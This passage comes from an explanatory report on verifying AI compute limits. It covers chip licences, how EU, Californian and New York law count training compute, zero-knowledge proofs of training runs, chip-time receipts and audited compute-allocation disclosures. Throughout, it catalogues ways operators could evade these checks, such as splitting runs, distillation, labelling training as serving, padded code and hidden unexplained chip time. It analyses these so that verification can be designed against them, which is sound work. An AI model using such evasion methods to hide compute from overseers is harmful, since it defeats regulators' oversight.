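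Whether licences stop slow accumulation depends on how the regulator issues them. If the regulator renews every licence automatically, licences limit only the rate of computation, and an operator can keep a run slow enough to stay within the limit, as it could with a time window. Licences limit the total only if the regulator sometimes refuses to renew them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose approving licences automatically in normal conditions and refusing them if, for example, a chip moves to a forbidden country or its owner becomes a disallowed user. The regulator could also ask for a proof about the operator's total so far before renewing a licence.

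Owners might save up licences so that their chips keep working after the regulator refuses to issue more. With two unused licences for each chip, the example fleet could still do 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Petrie proposes that the regulator require signed evidence from the chips that they have used their old licences before it issues more. Small quotas also reduce what an owner can save, but O'Gara and colleagues note that they make owners renew more often.

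The organisation that signs licences can switch the chips off by not signing new ones. A lifetime cap removes that power once the chip is sold, but then nobody can lower the cap as methods improve or raise it for a hospital that uses up its allowance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a regulator with too much control over chips could overreach and hold back legitimate business. Petrie argues that chipmakers could distribute licences but should not decide whether to grant them, because they might approve licences to avoid bad publicity. Chipmakers would still have considerable power, since their keys sign the firmware. Anyone who stole such a key, or persuaded an employee to misuse it, could make chips that work without licences.

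Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two thirds, to sign each licence. The choice matters most in a treaty between rivals. If every signature is required, any one government can shut down all the others' chips by refusing to sign. If two out of three are enough, two governments can keep their own chips running while they cut off the third.

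## Totals for a single training run

Lifetime caps and licences limit everything a chip does, but the laws in the European Union, California and New York attach duties to the compute that goes into a single model. Capability also depends on compute per model. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which models with more training compute were better at predicting the next token. An operator that trains ten unrelated models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP in all, but no model becomes more capable from the compute used on the other nine. The total over all the operator's chips would be the same if it had trained one model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

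To bound the compute used to train one model, the prover needs the share $m_i(t)$ of each chip's work that went to that model. A chip's counter can't measure this share, because training a model and answering users' questions both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which the counter adds to the same total. A run can also pause for a week, move to other chips, or share its chips with other jobs.

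Even someone who could read all the logs might struggle to tell where a training run begins. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) start a model's life at the "large pre-training run", the main run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and on the chips the last big experiment could look the same as the first hours of the real run. The end is no clearer, because the Commission treats anything the same provider later does to the model, even after release, as part of the same model. The total can therefore keep growing as long as the developer keeps working on it.

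### What the laws count

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts the compute used in activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that a model produced). The European Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, especially any that directly updated its parameters. That includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

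The compute used to generate private synthetic data counts in full. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. Synthetic data that anyone can access is exempt, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. The Commission also exempts safety tests, failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge, and the training of separate reward models that score the main model's answers.

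California counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's amended act does the same. Neither definition mentions synthetic data or failed experiments, so a developer has to judge whether compute used to make training data counts as compute used to train the model.

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test than the Commission's. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating synthetic data that could train any model would not count, although they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists it. They argue that a company that generates data itself should not be worse off than one that buys it.

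| Computation | EU act and guidelines | California and New York | Erben and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | counts | counts | counts |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | counts | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning | counts | counts | counts |
| Generating private training data | counts, including discarded samples | not mentioned | counts only if the data depend on the model's current state |
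| Generating public training data | exempt | not mentioned | same test as for private data |
| Failed experiments | exempt | not mentioned | exempt |

These differences can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 10^24 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 2.5 × 10^24 on private synthetic data and 3 × 10^24 on failed experiments. The chips' counters show 1.35 × 10^25. The EU total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues' test gives 8 × 10^24 if the synthetic data could be used to train any model. The developer could reduce the EU total to 8 × 10^24 by publishing the synthetic data, without changing the model.

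The definition matters much more for some training methods. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. A total that left out the search would omit more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because the positions from self-play were useful mainly to the version of the program that generated them.

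One proposal would let developers leave out minor techniques that together take less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a training run of up to 1.25 × 10^25 could then pass.

Some shares depend on what happens later. If a developer trains three versions of a model and plans to release one, nobody can say which work was a failed experiment until the developer chooses. A prover could seal provisional shares every hour and correct them afterwards, but each correction would be a chance to move work out of the total.

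### A running total inside the proof

Peigné and colleagues start from a declared run and check the computation itself, which avoids dividing up the chips' work. Their design uses Merkle trees, which reduce a large file to one short number called the root. The developer hashes each block of the file to get a short fingerprint that changes if the block does, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs until one is left. To prove later that a block was in the file, the developer reveals the block and the few other fingerprints needed to recompute the root.

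Before training, the developer publishes a single hash $h$ of everything it is committing to:

$$h = H\bigl(H(\text{spec}) \,\|\, R(W_0) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, H(\text{claims})\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is a hash, $R$ is a Merkle root and $\|$ joins values. The specification is private and describes one complete training step, including the size of every layer, the number format and the order of the data. $W_0$ is the model's starting parameters. The claims contain the run's maximum FLOP count, which is public. European developers already have to estimate this figure, since the Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run starts.

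The verifier then picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step from $W_0$ and proves that it followed the specification. Without this test, the published hash would only record what the developer intended to do.

During the run, the chips compute Merkle roots of six arrays of numbers in each layer at every step, and the developer links the roots into a chain of hashes. Independently, a device on the cables between servers, which Peigné and colleagues call a network tap, fingerprints the traffic. Without the tap, the developer could write a consistent record of a computation that never happened.

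The proof also carries a running total:

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}(t), \qquad F(t) \le F_{\max}$$

$F_{\text{step}}(t)$ comes from the specification, so this is a count from the model's design and not a meter reading. It doesn't depend on the number format, and it leaves out calculations that chips repeat to save memory. The imaginary run from earlier had 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. If each step uses 10 million tokens, it takes

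$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^7 = 6 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

The run's total reaches 9 × 10^24 after 1.5 million steps. If $F_{\max}$ is 9.5 × 10^24, the developer could complete 1,583,333 steps in all, and no valid proof would exist for the next one.

The update adds one addition and one comparison to each step's proof. The developer doesn't have to prove every step, however. In this kind of pre-training every step costs the same, so $F(t)$ is just $t$ times the cost of a step, and a proof of any one step can check the total from that step's place in the chain. (The running total is public, so it also shows how far the run has got.)

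### Sampled checks

The verifier chooses which steps to check using a random number that it seals before training begins and reveals only after signing the end of the chain, so the developer can't know the steps in advance. For each chosen step, the developer loads the parameters from that point, repeats the computation and gives the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The program checks a random selection of the numbers against the published roots. If it checks 4,605 numbers from an array, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of the array is about 10^-20.

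Repeating a training step must give exactly the same numbers. Graphics chips don't normally guarantee this, because they may add numbers in a different order each time. Peigné and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent from forcing a fixed order on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s. They estimate that all the extra work the developer must do during a large run adds about 2 to 10 per cent to its cost.

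The developer also has to be able to reproduce any step. Saving the parameters of the example run at every step would take 300 petabytes, so the developer would more likely save occasional checkpoints, along with everything needed to replay the steps between them exactly. If it can't reproduce a step the verifier chooses, the verifier rejects the run and does not choose another step.

Peigné and colleagues' example is 1,000 sampled steps in a run where 1 per cent of the steps are false. The chance that the sample misses all of them is

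$$(1 - 0.01)^{1000} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 1 in 23,000. Other possible errors add to this, but by their calculation it is the largest term. The sample is much weaker against rarer cheating:

| Share of false steps | False steps in the example run | Chance that 1,000 samples miss all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,000 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 150 | 90% |

A single false step in the example run has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being discovered, but it is hard to hide much compute in a few steps. To add 10 per cent to the total, 1,500 false steps would each have to do 101 times their declared work. A step that should take 1.5 seconds would then take two and a half minutes, and a network tap that recorded times would show the gaps.

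### Three ways to under-declare

A developer trying to appear to stay under a compute limit has a narrower aim than one falsifying its training in general. Peigné and colleagues identify three ways to do more work than the declaration allows, and a check for each that takes little compute.

The developer could train a larger model than it declared. Wider layers change the shape of the Merkle tree of the parameters, so asking to see one parameter is enough to expose them. If there are more layers, the declared chain stops too early, so the corrections from the backward pass don't match. The servers also exchange more data than the specification implies.

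These checks assume that the committed parameters are the ones in use. A developer might commit to a small model and record its steps honestly while training a large one on the same machines. Detecting this depends on the tap, because the traffic would not match any replay of the small model.

Another possibility is extra data. If a developer trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, a share $1 - 1/\alpha$ of the steps uses data missing from the committed dataset. The chance that $Q$ random checks of the input will find at least one such step is

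$$1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

Two checks give a 99 per cent chance of catching a training run that used ten times its declared data. Seven checks are enough for the same chance if the run used twice the declared data, and 49 if it used 10 per cent more than declared.

The developer could also train for more steps. The servers have to exchange updates at every step, so the verifier compares the number of exchanges that the tap recorded with the number of steps in the chain. The comparison needs no cryptographic proof and also catches a developer that goes through the declared data twice.

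Peigné and colleagues estimate that checks for these three methods would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a model of 405 billion parameters. Verifying every aspect of the training to a general standard could cost $7 million to $14 million. The cheaper checks depend heavily on the tap, which misses traffic between chips inside one server. Nobody has yet worked out a stable way to match the raw traffic on the cables to the numbers in the model.

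The design is still a proposal, and the estimate of 36 months to a proof of concept assumes that several fields make progress together. The riskiest step is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model of even a million parameters, which nobody has demonstrated. A fundamental obstacle there would mean redesigning the protocol.

The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. The data determines which sub-networks are used, so the specification can't fix them in advance. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during the run, or training across several data centres, where different parties may control the cables.

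The gap in reinforcement learning matters because all three laws count that compute. DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of its R1 model's compute for training after pre-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. The running total also leaves out compute used to make the dataset before the run. For the developer with 7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, the proof would cover two thirds of the EU total, and the verifier would need other evidence for the remaining 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

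### One model from several runs

A proof about one run also does not prevent a developer from using several runs to make a model. Ansari (2026) reports that Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Beyond Training*, identify four techniques for getting frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller, already trained model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a trained model and continue training it, or use far more compute than usual when the model answers questions.

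How much compute these routes hide depends on the definition. The table assumes that one company does all the work. In the distillation row, a large "teacher" model with 500 billion parameters, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, generates 5 trillion tokens of private text. A smaller "student" model with 100 billion parameters then trains on that text.

| Route to the final model | Largest single run | EU total for the final model | All the compute behind it |
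|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs of 9 × 10^24, each continuing from the last | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Average of three separate models of 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Distillation | 5 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| One run of 9 × 10^24, then heavy compute for each answer | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24, plus the answers |

**Continued training.** A developer can stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, declare the run finished and start a new one from the same parameters. Peigné and colleagues' proof passes for each run, since the committed $W_0$ can be any set of parameters. They discuss an upgrade that would prove where the starting parameters came from, but they don't consider it ready.

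The EU definition adds the runs together if the same provider did them. If another company continues the training, that company counts as a provider under the European Commission's *General FAQ* only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose a company takes a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model and adds 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The resulting model's total training compute is 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, but by that test alone the second company isn't a provider, and the first never reached the threshold. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

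**Merged models.** Averaging the parameters of several models takes almost no compute, so it adds almost nothing to a running total. The European Commission adds up the compute that went into all the parameters. Erben and colleagues would do the same for models trained on different data, but would count a shared starting model only once. For separate models joined into a mixture of experts, they would use the largest total instead of the sum. They admit that a developer could then hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

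The choice between the sum and the largest total also affects low-communication training, in which distant sites average their copies of a model. If ten sites do 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, the sum is 1.5 × 10^25. If a rule allowed the largest total to be used for any combination of models, a developer could report this run at a tenth of its actual compute.

For distillation, the EU exempts the compute that trained the teacher but counts the compute used to generate private data with the teacher. In the table, generating the text takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student takes 3 × 10^24, for a total of 8 × 10^24. If the developer made the text public, only 3 × 10^24 would count.

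A cap on every run would do better here, because the teacher's own run exceeds it. But it would not stop a teacher and a student that each stay just under the cap. It is also unclear how much of the teacher's compute should count toward the student's total. Erben and colleagues know of no reliable way to measure how much of a student's ability comes from the compute spent on another model.

A model can perform better by using more compute when it answers, either by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer or by reasoning at length before it replies. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers once might need only 10^24 with repeated attempts or longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, not measured, so the real trade-off could be quite different. Neither the EU threshold nor the American reporting rule of 2023 counted compute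 used for answers.

A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce each token. Ten thousand attempts at a 1,000-token answer take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, so the example fleet could answer five questions a second this way at full speed. The chips' counters would record all of this computation, but the training total would not change unless the developer trained a model on the results. Then, under the EU rules, every private attempt would count as synthetic data, including the 9,999 that the developer discarded.

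Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, alongside controls on how people use them.

### Lineage totals

A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models and training stages from which it was made. For continued, enlarged and merged models, the natural reply is to bound the whole lineage. If $A(v)$ is the set containing model $v$'s final run and every earlier run that contributed to it, the statement is

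$$\sum_{u \in A(v)} F(u) \;\le\; B$$

where $F(u)$ is the compute of run $u$. If each run ends with a sealed total, the verifier can multiply the commitments together and ask for one range proof.

The verifier also has to know that the list of earlier runs is complete. In Peigné and colleagues' design, the hash chain contains a root of the final parameters, and the developer publishes a root of the starting parameters for a later run. If the two roots match, the later run continues the earlier one. But a developer can easily avoid a match by reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the layers around it to fit. This changes the root completely but leaves the model's answers the same up to rounding.

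A drafter therefore can't treat the absence of a match as proof of a fresh start. A safer rule would require every run either to start from parameters that an earlier proof covers, or to prove that its starting parameters came from a public random seed. Merged models need a further proof that the new parameters are the average of the registered ones. These requirements extend the published design, and nobody has tested them.

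A developer who builds on someone else's freely available model needs the maker's sealed total and enough secret information to complete the range proof. If the maker published neither a proof nor a figure, the developer can only estimate the total. Distillation leaves no matching parameters, and tracing it through the data soon becomes impossible because ordinary web pages now contain text from many models. A rule that counted every source would eventually include most earlier language models in the lineage of each new one.

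Lineage totals can also count the same work more than once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three specialised versions with 1.5 × 10^24 more each, and averages them into one model. Each version has a lineage total of 7.5 × 10^24. Adding the three gives 2.25 × 10^25, but the work done was 1.05 × 10^25. The statement has to add distinct runs, not the totals of the parent models. If each run has a single registered commitment, the verifier can see that the base run's commitment appears three times and multiply it in only once.

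Totals for different models can't be added together, because models built on the same base each include its compute. If a company makes fifty versions of a base model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, spending another 10^23 FLOP on each, every version has a lineage total of 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Those totals sum to 4.05 × 10^26 FLOP, about 31 times the 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP that the chips performed. A bound on an operator's total compute should use readings from the chips.

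Correct addition also doesn't solve the problem of old models. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and spends 5 × 10^23 on an update every month passes 10^25 in the fifth month, though the model may be little more capable than the original. Erben and colleagues raise the same objection to adding up the compute of merged models, whose abilities grow by less than their compute. The full sum is right for a bound meant to limit compute, but it will sometimes pick out the wrong models if the bound is meant to identify capable ones. The EU lets a provider above the threshold argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. A cryptographic proof only shows whether the total is under the bound, so a treaty that relied on one would need its own procedure for such appeals.

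## Accounting for all chip time

A developer can prove that each of its declared training runs stayed under 10^25 FLOP, counting every earlier run in the lineage, and still have trained a larger model that it never declared. This is because a running-total proof covers only the run the developer committed to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, therefore gives the verifier two tasks. The verifier has to check that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, either on chips it knows about or on hidden ones.

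The chip register is meant to deal with hidden chips. For known chips, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the operator attributes the chips' capacity to declared uses and the verifier examines the remainder. They point out that an operator who wants to cheat will evade whichever check is easiest to evade, so excellent proofs about declared runs do not make up for poor accounting.

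### Receipts that add up

Petrie and colleagues propose putting tamper-proof processors beside AI chips, and these could keep the records. Whenever a chip produces a result, such as a set of updated parameters, its processor attaches a signed receipt, which might list X, Y and Z FLOP contributed by chips A, B and C. The next processor to use that result adds its own chip's work to the receipt and passes it on, so the total for a finished model can be traced back to its random starting parameters.

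A developer can use receipts for everything its chips did to support a claim that they did not carry out a training run above the threshold. The developer shows that no receipt belongs to such a run and that the receipts together fill the chips' capacity. Chips that were idle or switched off get receipts too.

Let there be $N$ registered chips and a period of $T$ seconds. Receipt $j$ covers $a_j$ seconds of chip time and $q_j$ FLOP of work. $I$ is verified idle time, and $U$ is the time that nothing explains. The statement is

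$$\sum_j a_j + I + U = N\,T, \qquad U \le u\,N\,T, \qquad \sum_{j \in r} q_j \le B \;\text{ for every training run } r$$

where $u$ is the largest unexplained share the verifier will accept. On one day the example fleet has 240,000 chip-hours. If the receipts show 90,000 for a declared training run and 120,000 for answering users' questions, and 24,000 were idle, then 6,000 chip-hours, or 2.5 per cent, are unexplained. An operator that deletes a receipt for 10,000 chip-hours raises the remainder to 16,000.

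The first two conditions count time because a FLOP count would leave much of every operator's chip capacity unexplained. The 26-day run in the earlier example reached 43 per cent of peak speed, so 57 per cent of the chips' FLOP capacity would look unexplained even though the run occupied every chip.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the study by Petrie and colleagues, discusses several ways to check what a receipt describes. The system could keep detailed logs for people to audit, or developers could declare each job's operations in a form the processor can verify. The hardware could also accept jobs only through a restricted software framework, which would make automatic checks much simpler but limit what developers can write.

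Petrie and colleagues still need a way to stop developers from hiding compute in inputs, such as a file that passes for ordinary training data, but they think this is probably solvable. Existing chips are a bigger obstacle. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation chips would resist a determined state, and they estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

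### How small the remainder must be

At full speed, the example fleet can do 3.15 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If 5 per cent of its time is unexplained, the operator could have done 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, which is more than the European threshold. A hidden run at 40 per cent of full speed would reach 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the verifier could rely on that figure only if it knew that the operator could not run the chips faster.

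| Chips | Capacity in a year | 5% unexplained | Unexplained share equal to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.32% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 0.03% |

An operator could also add unexplained work to a declared run. With a threshold of $L_{\text{law}}$ and chips of top speed $H$, the verifier needs

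$$B + u\,N\,T\,H \;\le\; L_{\text{law}}$$

Baker and colleagues suggest halving the limits on declared and undeclared uses so that small violations of both cannot add up to a large one. For the example fleet, that means limiting each declared run to 5 × 10^24 and the unexplained share to 1.6 per cent a year.

The length of the period matters here, as it did for the time windows. In a thirty-day account, 5 per cent of the example fleet's time is only 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but an operator can use the same margin every month. The verifier therefore has to add up the remainders over at least as long as a hidden run might last.

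The verifier also needs evidence that chips reported as idle were idle. An example of a company's compute use in a proposal discussed below puts idle chips at 7 per cent, including spares, breakdowns and new racks not yet in service. For the example fleet, that would be 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year, so the verifier cannot rely on the operator's report alone. A signed usage-counter reading of zero would confirm that a chip was idle, and an electricity meter on each server would at least show whether the chips were drawing the power that heavy work needs.

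Baker and colleagues aim only to catch uses that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months. Five thousand example chips running at 40 per cent of full speed do 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, equal to the 5 per cent remainder on 10,000 chips. On 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent remainder would hide a run above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

### Receipts that claim too much

An operator that must account for all its chip time can gain by over-reporting, because it can use the falsely reported hours for hidden work. Under a limit on total compute, it gains by under-reporting. Baker and colleagues list ways to over-report. An operator could claim the same job twice, submit code padded with calculations that it never ran, or claim to have run a model whose answers it could predict with less compute. A verifier can look for duplicates and ask the operator to reproduce the model's intermediate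 results. Padded code is the hardest of the three to detect.

Even an honest receipt has to convert work into time, and a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job. The first of Baker and colleagues' three approaches assumes that the operator ran its declared work efficiently:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per chip-hour} \times \text{assumed utilisation}}$$

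The imaginary 26-day run took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, by the formula from the model's design, and occupied 6.24 million chip-hours. An example chip can do 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say developers commonly reach in training, the run accounts for 5 million chip-hours. The other 1.24 million, a fifth of the total, are unexplained although the operator did nothing wrong. If the verifier accepts 40 per cent instead, the honest operator passes. But an operator that secretly reached 50 per cent could do the declared run and use the remaining 1.24 million chip-hours for 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier help honest operators reach the assumed utilisation. Operators might pay for this help, since it would lower their costs.

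Their second approach estimates the number of operations from power use and other measurements, then limits how many the operator may attribute to repeated calculations. Its accuracy depends on the power readings, which have the weaknesses described earlier. The third compares the pattern of power use and data traffic over time with what the declared job should produce. An operator might defeat it by compressing a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern.

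### Training or serving

The condition on training runs works only if the receipts distinguish training from serving, which means answering users. A bound on all the work would not need this distinction, but popular services would fail such a bound, as with the operator totals earlier. Suppose 100 million people each ask two questions a day, and a model with 100 billion parameters gives 1,000-token answers. Writing the answers takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year, not counting reading the questions. Accounting for all chip time lets this provider pass because its serving receipts don't belong to any training run.

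It also gives a dishonest operator a reason to label training as serving. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, examines how a cloud provider could spot customers who split or modify their jobs to avoid regulation. If an operator runs its own data centre, the verifier needs evidence the operator cannot edit.

Verification can start by re-running samples. The operator seals a record of the prompts and answers, the verifier chooses some at random, and a secure computer runs the declared model on those prompts again. For training, the computer repeats the work between two saved copies of the model. If the results match, the declared job probably took place, but the chips may also have done other work.

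Re-running a computation rarely gives an exact match unless the operator forces the chips to add in a fixed order. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that current prototypes tolerate about 1 per cent error when they re-run a model's answers, and raises the concern that a model in undeclared reinforcement learning could therefore produce 1 per cent of the answers. On the example fleet, 1 per cent of a year's capacity is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

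A commenter on the post replies that the error rate is per token, so an honest answer of 1,000 tokens would have about ten mismatches. An answer from another model would have far more, so checking whole answers would expose the substitution. An operator could still hide data in the few tokens that may differ, but the verifier can measure how unlikely each mismatched token is, which further limits how much data can be hidden.

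The post's author thinks that re-running answers with less than 0.01 per cent of room for hidden data would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around such limits, unless AI sped up the research, and that governments might need about a year to put the limits in place.

Network records can help show whether the chips did anything besides the declared job. Servers that train one model together must exchange updates, while a server that only answers questions mostly receives prompts and sends text. Cankaya's design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses taps on the cables to seal a record of the traffic. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier receives only the seals. Later the verifier picks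 random stretches of the record, and a secure computer re-runs the declared jobs to check whether they explain the traffic.

According to Baker and colleagues, the general problem of showing from such records that a cluster ran only the declared code is unsolved. Data volume is another difficulty, because a tap carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. It therefore has to sample the traffic or process it immediately. Taps also miss traffic inside a server, and low-communication training reduces the traffic between servers.

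A memory check could make up for some of this. Training a model takes more of a chip's memory than serving it, because the chip also has to hold the corrections to the parameters and the running averages used to apply them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could fill most of a cluster's memory with random data, or with the declared model, and ask for it back. The verifier would have to time the reply, since the operator could otherwise move the data to a disk, train, and fetch it when asked. Some memory must also stay free for users' conversations. Cankaya lists memory checks only as an optional addition to the taps.

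In late 2026, re-running samples is the most developed of these methods. Prototypes exist for serving, and researchers have done limited tests of checks on training records, mostly against known attacks. Cankaya intends to build the taps from off-the-shelf parts, but the draft is a reference design, and Cankaya asks readers to find mistakes in it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the properties that people can verify now or soon. That seems fair if the operator cooperates, but Baker and colleagues expect that a state could evade verification by chips and sensors until research makes substantial progress.

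Simulations and other scientific work on the same chips also need receipts. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running samples of the simulations, judging from the code that a job is not AI, or moving the work to other kinds of chip.

### Disclosing how compute is divided

Several groups that want to slow AI development have proposed rules about how much of a company's compute may go to each use. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, suggests that companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish the code and results from the 25 per cent, with limited exceptions. A company that used that compute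 for capabilities research would then have to share the work with its competitors.

Such a rule depends on someone checking the division. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see follows the claimed division and that there is no other compute. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing development needs these checks, including rules that don't mention compute. If companies had to wait some months before using a new model internally, for example, a company could break that rule by running the model on unmonitored chips.

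*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week later, describes the bookkeeping. A company logs every job's chip-hours with details such as chip type, who started the job, and the model or data used. It converts the hours of different chips to a common unit, then uses AI and human reviewers to separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. Every two weeks or so it publishes the result with an estimated error rate, and a third party audits it. In the paper's example, before any slowdown, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research, 19 per cent goes to serving customers, 7 per cent is idle, and the rest goes to smaller categories.

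One of these is a 2 per cent slice for customer answers that the company later trains on. Dean and Larsen count this as capabilities work. The AI Futures Project would go further and have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise a company could have a customer generate training data and send it back, and the compute would count as serving.

The published report would also describe about 30 projects not labelled as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute actually went to capabilities research, 30 draws would miss all of it about 4 per cent of the time. If a fiftieth did, they would miss it 55 per cent of the time. Even if such a project is drawn, someone has to recognise it from the description.

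Dean and Larsen say this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies were trying hard to cheat, though nobody has yet run such a system. They are particularly worried about companies using outside compute or misclassifying capabilities research, both of which can happen without any intent to deceive. To discourage misreporting, they would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry real liability.

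Companies already publish some compute shares without such an audit. Anthropic says 6 to 12 per cent of its computing resources go to safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*.

### A share or an amount

Let $Q_R$ be the compute an operator spends on capabilities research and $Q$ all the compute it uses. A bound on the amount says that $Q_R \le B$. A bound on the share says that

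$$Q_R \;\le\; s\,Q$$

If $s$ is one tenth, the operator has to prove that $Q - 10\,Q_R$ is not negative. The verifier can compute a commitment to this difference by dividing the commitment to $Q$ by the tenth power of the commitment to $Q_R$, then ask for one range proof on it.

If every meter reads 5 per cent low, a limit on a share of compute gives the same result, because both sides of the inequality shrink equally, but a limit on the amount would allow about 5 per cent more work. Errors that affect research and serving differently, such as misclassified jobs, can still change the result for a share.

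The 6 per cent error affects the two statements differently. If it is a share of all the company's compute, a reported 10 per cent for capabilities research could really be 16 per cent. That would weaken a slowdown without ending it, but actual use under a 5 per cent allowance like the AI Futures Project's could be more than double the limit. On the example fleet, 6 per cent of a year's capacity is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so an audit with that error could not rule out a hidden run above the European threshold.

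A fixed share also permits more research as the fleet grows. The world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a report in the Croatian technology press. If the example fleet grew at that rate and ran at full speed:

| Year | Capacity | Research allowed by a 10% cap | Research allowed by a fixed cap of 3.2 × 10^25, as a share |
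|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3% |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 0.9% |

An operator can also lower its research share without cutting the amount of research it does. If it spends 20 per cent of its compute on research, then doubles its fleet and uses all the new chips for serving, the share falls to 10 per cent.

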